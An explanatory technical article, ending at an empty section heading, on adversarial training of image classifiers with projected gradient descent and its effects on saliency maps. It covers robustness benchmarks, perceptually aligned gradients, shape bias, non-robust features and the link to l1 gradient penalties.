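# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent and the interpretability of the models it produces

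## What are adversarial training and saliency maps?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to deliberately altered versions of its training data, so that small changes to an input do not change the model's prediction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its now standard form, as a defence against people who tamper with inputs to make a model fail. A saliency map shows how much each part of an input mattered to a model's prediction, usually as a heat map over a photograph.

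Adversarial training comes from computer security and saliency maps from work on explaining models, but both use the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. An attacker follows this derivative to find a damaging change to the input, and the simplest saliency map is a plot of it. Training against attacks therefore changes the maps too. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the derivatives of adversarially trained models line up with visible features of the image much better than those of ordinary models. Whether such maps are also better explanations depends largely on what an explanation is meant to do.

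### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function with adjustable weights θ that takes an image x (a list of pixel values) and returns one score for each class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), calls the raw scores logits and uses the softmax function to turn them into probabilities: p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(c)), where z(k) is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes c. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

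The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives the true label. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the training images small, and the result is called a standard model.

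An adversarial example is an input x + δ that differs only slightly from x but receives a different, wrong label. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which people barely notice.

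The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that random noise needs very large variance to fool most networks, while a tiny crafted perturbation can do so for virtually any image. A linear score gives some intuition. If the score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights of equal magnitude, a perturbation that pushes every pixel in the harmful direction shifts the score in proportion to d, whereas random pushes mostly cancel and shift it in proportion to the square root of d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the crafted perturbation shifts the score nearly 400 times as much as a random one of the same size per pixel.

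### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the training objective. Instead of minimising the expected loss on the data, they minimise the expected loss on the worst permitted version of the data:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss for one image and the current weights. The outer minimum represents training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels. The formula is appealing because it isn't tied to a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can cause a high loss on that image, regardless of how it was designed.

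Computing the inner maximum exactly for a deep network takes too much computation, so the method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training images, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. Keep only the sign of each entry, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to δ.
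3. Project δ back into the permitted set. For an l-infinity budget this means clipping every entry to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the loss on the final x + δ, with the original label, and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent on that loss.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing because the inner loop increases the loss, which is descent on the negative loss. With an l2 budget, the usual variant steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer. The inner loop also accounts for the extra computation in adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for an iteration with the customary ten-step attack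 at nine times that of a regular one.

A model with two input features is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is s = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, and it predicts +1 when s is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.4) with true label +1, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the prediction is right, and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−s)) is 0.513. The l-infinity budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.06. δ starts at zero instead of at a random point to keep the arithmetic short.

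Raising the loss means lowering the score, so the loss gradient has the opposite signs to the weights, negative for x₁ and positive for x₂. The first step gives δ = (−0.06, +0.06) and a score of 0.25. The second would give (−0.12, +0.12), which exceeds the budget, so the projection brings it back to (−0.1, +0.1). The score is now 0.15 and the loss is 0.621. No permitted perturbation can lower the score further, because the total drop of 0.25 equals the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 2.5. The prediction stays the same, but a budget of 0.2 would have allowed the score to fall to −0.1, which would have flipped the prediction.

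The weight update then uses the perturbed input (0.2, 0.5) instead of the original (0.3, 0.4). With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent moves the weights from (2, −0.5) to about (2.09, −0.27), and the score on the same perturbed input rises from 0.15 to 0.28. The next time this example comes up, the attack computes a new perturbation using the new weights.

In this linear case, a single step of size 0.1 would have reached the same corner. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and is older than PGD. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so relying on a single step can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD.

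PGD climbs a loss surface with many separate peaks, so it is not obvious why it should do better. The evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the end points lay far apart but their loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Any one run therefore gives a fair estimate of what first-order attacks (those that use only gradients) can achieve, though a rare higher peak could still exist.

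Danskin's theorem partly justifies the outer step, because it shows that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold when activation functions have kinks and the maxima are only approximate, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Network size also mattered, since small networks that could learn the ordinary task ended up predicting one class for every input under PGD training.

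### How robust the trained models are

In the first results, adversarial training worked much better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues let attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their standard network classified 99.2% of unmodified test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network, or robust model, classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, they let attacks change each pixel by up to 8/255 and used a seven-step attack in training. The robust model classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

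Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed where PGD failed. Researchers now mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, collects the results. Its leading CIFAR-10 entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a large convolutional network trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports slightly higher accuracy with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top leaderboard entry for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes and is usually tested with a budget of 4/255.

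| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Model | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard model on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top entry on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.67% |
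| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top leaderboard entry in Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The RobustBench leaderboard has hardly changed lately. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, notes that its newest model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the Bartoldson model first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the best CIFAR-10 model, but RobustBench lowers that figure to 73.10% because of an attack adapted to that model's defence. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did better than the leaderboard's best result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reaching 71.0% under AutoAttack with a one-billion-parameter model and more than a billion web images. Robust models also tend to be somewhat less accurate on unmodified images than standard models of the same design.

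Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, however large the model and dataset. In a small human test they ran, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Adversarial noise is supposed to be imperceptible, so this was an early hint that perturbations made against robust models have visible content.

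### From gradients to saliency maps

An attribution assigns each input feature a number for its importance to a prediction, and a saliency map displays those numbers as an image. The simplest attribution is the input gradient. It can be interpreted through a first-order expansion, which *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives for the loss as L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ, where g is the gradient at x and δ is a small perturbation. A large entry in g marks a pixel where a small change would affect the loss a lot. A saliency map shows the values in g, often as magnitudes, whereas PGD uses their signs.

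Some authors plot the gradient of the loss and others the gradient of a class score, and the two can differ. For cross-entropy, the loss gradient is Σ p(k)∇z(k) − ∇z(y), where p(k) is the model's probability for class k, z(k) is the logit for that class, and y is the true class. This combines the gradients of all the logits. As p(y) approaches 1, the loss gradient shrinks towards zero, while the gradient of the true class's logit may stay large.

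The input gradient also has a blind spot, because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x. Suppose a score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, though the feature accounts for the entire score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the input:

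IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the class score, i indexes the features, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the plateau example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′). For the linear score in the PGD example, with a baseline of (0, 0), they are 0.6 and −0.2, which sum to the score of 0.4. The plain gradient for that score is the weights, 2 and −0.5. The choice of baseline is a weakness, since a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, whatever their role.

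SmoothGrad reduces the static seen in the gradient maps of standard models. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this tens of times and averages the maps. Averaging cancels out fluctuations that differ between noisy copies and keeps what the maps have in common.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer, where each channel holds a coarse grid of activations. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get a weight for that channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The grid may have only 7 by 7 cells, so the enlarged map is almost inevitably smooth and blob-like, and it can locate an object but not trace its edges.

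Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs, not its gradients. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the class score for each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighted by those scores. A pixel ranks high if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution. Both methods query the model on images with parts hidden, a kind of image absent from its training data.

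All of these methods change how a saliency map is computed from a given model, whereas adversarial training changes the model itself. A cleaner map from a robust model explains that model, and may be of little use to someone who had hoped to understand the standard one.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Papers on robust models use the word for several properties, and a map can have one without the others.

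The most visible quality of a saliency map is its resemblance to the object. Researchers call input gradients perceptually aligned when people can recognise features of the object, or of some target class, in them. Wang, Luo and colleagues score this without human judges by mapping where the image and its gradient each have strong local variation, then measuring how much the two maps overlap. Across 38 vision models, the scores ranked pairs of models by robustness in the same order as actual attacks did about 84% of the time. Resemblance in this sense evidently correlates with robustness, but it is weak evidence that a map explains the model, because an edge detector can produce a map that resembles the object without using any model.

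Resemblance also does not mean that a model sorts images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of the models confidently disagreed, and sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% to 86.8% for the majority vote of the other participants. The models' average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models can match each answer, so the informative result is that no model did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other robust models that had no part in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while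 participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

An attribution is sparse when it is concentrated on a few features. A common measure of sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same attribution and close to 1 when a few pixels out of many have nearly all of it. A sparse map is quicker to read, but it can still highlight the wrong pixels.

Stability has two versions. Input-side stability measures how little the map changes when a slight perturbation to the image leaves the prediction the same. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the model's output scores, because an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. The second version matters especially for robust models, because their outputs change less to begin with. Stability alone does not make a map useful, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable.

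Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution identifies the features that the model relies on. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow, even if a viewer expects it to highlight the dog. A typical test removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the score falls. However, removing pixels also makes the image strange, which may cause part of the fall. Tests on artificial data, where the experimenter has planted the relevant feature, avoid some of this difficulty but are less realistic.

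Testing whether saliency maps are useful to people requires experiments with people. Participants do a task, such as predicting the model's answer or noticing when it is wrong, and the experimenter compares their performance with and without the maps. Asking participants which map they prefer is easier and more common, but it mostly measures how closely a map resembles the input image.

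## How do the gradients of a robust model look different?

The difference is easiest to see in a plot. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel as an image, for both standard and robust models. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that merges similar classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" plots the gradients with very little processing. For MNIST, it shows positive values in blue and negative ones in red. For the two photographic datasets, it clips values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. It uses no smoothing or other refinement, which earlier work had needed to get anything recognisable out of a standard network. The standard models' gradients look like static, while those of the robust models follow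 edges and other features that a person would notice. Ten randomly chosen images per dataset show the same contrast, so it doesn't depend on selecting favourable images. Because of the rescaling, the plots compare only the pattern of the gradients and not their size.

Tsipras and colleagues gave an informal explanation. People don't notice tiny pixel changes, and adversarial training makes a model insensitive to them too, which should push it towards the features that people use. They called their experiments "only exploratory", but others have since seen the effect on quite different images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) shows that, on medical images of organs, a robust model's maps are more anatomically meaningful than a standard model's. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which covers attacks that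 reconstruct faces from a classifier, shows that the gradients of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

### Perturbations far beyond the training budget

A gradient plot describes the model at a single image. To see where repeated gradient steps lead, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on test images with budgets that were mostly far larger than in training. The l2 budget went from 1 in training to 40 in this test on Restricted ImageNet, and from 0.314 to 4.7 on CIFAR-10.

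When PGD was run on a standard model, the resulting image looked like the original photograph with noise added, whereas with a robust model it could often pass for a picture of another class. PGD had only raised the loss on the true label and used no pictures of the new class, so the new features must have come from the classifier. This also eased the worry that adversarial training, like some other defences, only seems robust because it makes the gradients useless to an attacker. Gradients that lead to a real change of class are clearly useful to one.

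*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) uses a targeted version of the test, in which PGD raises the score of a chosen class. It compares a standard network, an adversarially trained one, and one made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. Both robust networks produce features of the chosen class and the standard one does not, so the effect isn't unique to adversarial training.

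### Generating and repairing images with a classifier

If following the gradient adds features of a class to an image, a classifier can also generate crude images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, using a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained adversarially on ImageNet with an l2 budget of 3. They generated an image of a chosen class in three steps.

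1. Shrink the training images of that class by a factor of four and fit a multivariate normal distribution to them.
2. Draw a random sample from the distribution and enlarge it, which gives a coarse starting image.
3. Run PGD towards the chosen class, with 60 steps of length 1 and an l2 budget of 40 around the starting image.

Santurkar and colleagues measured the results with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary. On ImageNet the robust classifier scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN (then a leading image generator) and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10 it scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. On ImageNet the robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN by this measure,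 at 36.0 against 7.4. Their explanation is that the images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one used for the Inception Score. The higher ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence of realism. Kaur and colleagues used the same procedure on a smoothed network and noticed that the images often lacked overall coherence. For instance, their image of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes.

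The same method can repair images. To fill in a missing patch, Santurkar and colleagues lowered the loss for the image's class while penalising changes to the intact pixels. Most results looked plausible, even when they differed from the original, but some were clearly wrong. To sharpen a low-resolution image, they enlarged it and then used PGD to make small changes. On Restricted ImageNet, the results were barely closer to the true images, pixel by pixel, than those of ordinary bicubic enlargement (peak signal-to-noise ratios of 21.53 and 21.30). The images did look sharper, mostly in the parts that mattered for their class.

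One of their failures is more interesting for interpretability than the successes. They trained classifiers only to tell horses from zebras, then used PGD to turn one animal into the other. This worked with an l2 budget in training. With an l-infinity budget, the change from zebra to horse went wrong, apparently because the model had learned to associate horses with blue sky, a shortcut that following the gradient exposed.

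Robust gradients have also been used to guide diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) got better images by guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier's gradients than with a standard classifier's. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains its guiding classifier with PGD for this reason.

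### Two claims under one name

The term "perceptually aligned gradients" covers two different claims: that the gradient at an unmodified image highlights the regions that matter for its class, and that following the gradient for many steps produces recognisable features of a class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) pointed out this confusion in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. By their account, Kaur and colleagues mean the second claim, while Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, mean the first. But Ganz and colleagues also use the second meaning, since they decide whether a model has the property by running large targeted attacks and looking at the pictures.

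Only the claim about highlighting concerns saliency maps. A saliency map uses one gradient, computed at the image to be explained, whereas a generated picture adds up dozens of gradients, nearly all computed at images already altered from the original. A generated picture also shows what would raise a class's score, which may differ from what produced the score of a particular photograph. A striking generated picture is therefore only indirect support for a saliency map from the same model.

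### Shape and texture

Robust gradients follow outlines, so robust models may rely on shape more than standard models do. Standard networks seem to rely heavily on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), a standard ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared SmoothGrad maps and found that those of robust models were sparser than those of standard models and followed the contours of objects more closely, even in images with altered textures. They then measured accuracy on altered test images. Style transfer repainted each image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which disrupts texture but keeps the overall shape. Saturation pushed every pixel value towards 0 or 1. Patch shuffling cut the image into a grid and rearranged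 the pieces, which destroys shape but keeps local texture. Because robust models are less accurate even on unaltered images, they also included a deliberately underfitted standard model of similar accuracy.

The table gives their results on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 for the robust model. Each figure for altered images covers only images the model classified correctly before the change.

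| Test images | Standard | Underfitted standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Repainted by style transfer | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Strongest saturation | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 by 2 patches | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 by 4 patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

The robust model does better than the standard one when images lose their texture and worse when they lose their shape. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because the underfitted model behaves much more like the standard one. The style-transfer result is the weakest of these findings. Multiplying the two accuracies shows that the robust model was right both before and after repainting on about 13% of all test images, and the standard model on about 14%. The robust model did have an advantage on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its accuracy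 on the repainted images was 18.8%, against 7.3% for the standard model, and it was right both before and after repainting on about 10% of all test images, against about 5%.

Style transfer also doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly, as Zhang and Zhu acknowledged. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture in such pictures includes colour and pieces of outline, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture cue is really a shape. Both criticisms concern pictures that combine two classes, not Zhang and Zhu's painted versions, but both kinds of picture are made by style transfer.

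A more cautious reading is that robust models rely on coarse structure, while standard models also use fine detail. Zhang and Zhu's filtering experiment supports this. When they removed the fine detail from Caltech-256 images, a PGD-trained model classified 71.1% correctly, compared with 15.8% for the standard model. When they kept only the fine detail, the PGD-trained model classified 3.6% correctly and the standard model 16.5%. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also supports this reading. It describes robust networks as more shape-biased overall, but finds that their hidden neurons mostly detect low-level features and are not strongly specialised in shape or texture.

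The kind of attack used in training matters too. Zhang and Zhu trained networks against small spatial distortions instead of changes to pixel values. These networks were about as vulnerable to PGD as standard networks, and were also close to them by Zhang and Zhu's measure of distance between saliency maps.

### Robust and non-robust features

The first explanation for these differences was that an image contains two kinds of useful information, and adversarial training makes the model stop using one of them. Tsipras and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simple data distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the d remaining features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where d is large and η is small.

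If d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each weak feature gives the right label only about 52% of the time. But the average of the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely mainly on the weak features. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.08 can't change the sign of x₁, but can shift the average from 0.04y to −0.04y, which makes the classifier almost always wrong.

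Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unmodified inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under this attack. They also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier puts zero weight on every weak feature, which leaves an accuracy of 95% with or without the attack. Since a linear classifier's gradient is its weights, the standard classifier's gradient is spread over 10,000 weak features, while the robust classifier's involves only the single strong one. These gradients resemble the static and the clean outlines, respectively, in the plots. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard one gave weight to pixels with almost no relation to the label, while the robust one ignored all pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain level.

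Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this into general definitions. A feature is any function f that takes an image x and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates positively with the label y, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted perturbation δ, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called a non-robust feature.

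They then tried to separate the two kinds of features in real images. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust model's last hidden layer responded as it did to x. They gave the resulting image the same label as x. This should preserve the features that the robust model uses and scramble the rest. A new network trained on these images without attacks was substantially robust on the original test set. When they built the images from a standard model instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

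In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard model assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, networks trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. These perturbations might also have carried traces of robust features, so the researchers made a version in which every image of a class got the same new label, and visible features consistently predicted the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations evidently contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images and predict their class.

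If a standard model uses patterns that people can't see, the apparent noise in its saliency map may accurately reflect what the model relies on. Ilyas and colleagues argue that cleaning up such maps hides predictive features, and that an explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people only if training changes what the model relies on.

They also gave a small model in which adversarial training makes the gradient easier to interpret. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and the best linear classifier has gradient Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose μ = (1, 0.2) and the two features have variances 1 and 0.01. The gradient is then (1, 20), which points almost entirely along the second feature, though the classes differ mostly in the first. The angle between the gradient and μ is about 76 degrees. Adversarial training with an l2 budget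 is roughly like adding a constant to every variance. A constant of 0.1 changes the gradient to about (0.9, 1.8) and reduces the angle to 52 degrees. The example doesn't fully explain the resemblance in deep networks, but it shows how relying less on a precise, low-variance feature can turn the gradient towards the visible difference between classes.

Later work has qualified the account of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that adversarial examples could have causes other than these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, since they seem to help only when a network learns from labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026)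 reports that they can do harm even without an attacker, and identifies unmodified test images on which robust models outperform standard ones.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises the objection most relevant to saliency maps, proposing that many non-robust features respond to small but meaningful details, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns unrelated to the object. If so, some of the apparent static in a standard model's map would mark real parts of the animal in detail too fine for a viewer to recognise.

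### What inspection by eye cannot establish

Most of the evidence about how the gradients look consists of pictures. Ganz and colleagues wrote that perceptual alignment was a qualitative trait with no metric, and that an image can be changed in countless equally good ways to look more like a given class. A viewer can judge whether a gradient map is recognisable, but has no correct map to compare it with.

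A viewer also can't tell from a plot where the noise in a standard model's gradient map comes from. It may reflect non-robust features that the model uses, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest, but it may also be partly arbitrary. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The noisy map is faithful to the model if the noise reflects features the model uses, but unfaithful to the extent that the noise is arbitrary.

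A clean map can be unfaithful too, as a neat outline of the horse would be for the classifier that relied on blue sky.

Recognisable pictures can also make a model seem closer to human vision than it is. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a model assigns to a class. The overlap was about chance level for standard models and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

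## Why does adversarial training make saliency maps sparser?

An l-infinity attack raises the loss by an amount that depends mainly on the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient. Training against such attacks therefore works much like adding a penalty on that sum, and such a penalty tends to push small entries to zero. This argument is exact for linear models but approximate for deep networks, where the experiments only partly support it.

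### The worst-case loss as a gradient penalty

Suppose the budget ε is so small that the loss is nearly linear within it. A perturbation δ then raises the loss by about g · δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the input gradient of the loss, and the strongest attack is the δ that maximizes this sum. With an l-infinity budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε independently of the others, so the best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each pixel then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the loss rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|, which is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. With an l2 budget, the length of δ as a whole can be at most ε. The best δ then points along g with length ε, which raises the loss by about ε times the l2 norm of the gradient.

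Both results are cases of one formula:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖⋆, where ‖g‖⋆ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of g · δ

The quantity ‖g‖⋆ is the dual norm of the gradient. The l1 norm is dual to the l-infinity norm, and the l2 norm is dual to itself. Xie and Huo (2024) proved in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* that the error in this approximation, averaged over the data, shrinks faster than ε. Their proof needs a continuous gradient, which networks with kinked activation functions don't strictly have.

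The two-feature model used earlier to illustrate PGD gives an idea of how accurate the formula is. Its loss on the unmodified input was 0.513, and the loss gradient there has an l1 norm of about 1.00. For a budget of 0.1, the formula therefore predicts a worst-case loss of 0.613, compared with the exact value of 0.621.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) provide the best check for deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some on attacked images and others with an explicit penalty on the gradient's l1 or l2 norm. At matching strengths, the two kinds of training gave almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Even seven-step PGD training fitted the pattern, although PGD can exploit curvature that the formula ignores. However, their test attacks changed each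 pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about 1.3/255, far below the usual 8/255.

### Why an l1 penalty removes small entries

Suppose we choose a vector w to minimise ½‖w − a‖₂² + 0.1‖w‖, where a = (0.5, 0.05). The first term keeps w close to a, and the second penalises the size of w, measured by either the l1 or the l2 norm. The l1 norm moves each entry of a towards zero by 0.1, stopping at zero, so the solution is (0.4, 0). The l2 norm shortens the whole vector by 0.1 without changing its direction, so the solution is about (0.40, 0.04), and the small entry is still a tenth of the large one.

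Shrinking a nonzero entry by a small fixed amount lowers the l1 norm equally, however small the entry is. The same change lowers the l2 norm in proportion to the entry's size, so removing entries that are already small barely reduces it.

The contrast is much larger in high dimensions. Suppose two models have gradients with 10,000 entries. One gradient has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the other has every entry equal to 0.01. Both have an l2 norm of 1, so to first order an l2 attack does equal damage to both models. Their l1 norms are 1 and 100, so an l-infinity attack does a hundred times as much damage to the model with the spread-out gradient.

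Linear regression shows the same behaviour without any approximation, because the worst squared error on an example is exactly (|y − x · β| + ε‖β‖⋆)², where β is the vector of coefficients. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) fitted adversarially trained models to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. With an l-infinity budget, the coefficients were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, the standard regression method with an l1 penalty, and many were zero when the budget was large enough. With an l2 budget, they resembled those of ridge regression, which penalises the squared l2 norm and shrinks coefficients but generally doesn't remove any.

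Xie and Huo studied generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, as the number of examples n grows. They found that l-infinity training has a positive chance of setting an irrelevant coefficient to exactly zero, but only if the attack budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other attack norms they considered don't have this property at any rate of shrinkage.

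### How weak features lose their weight

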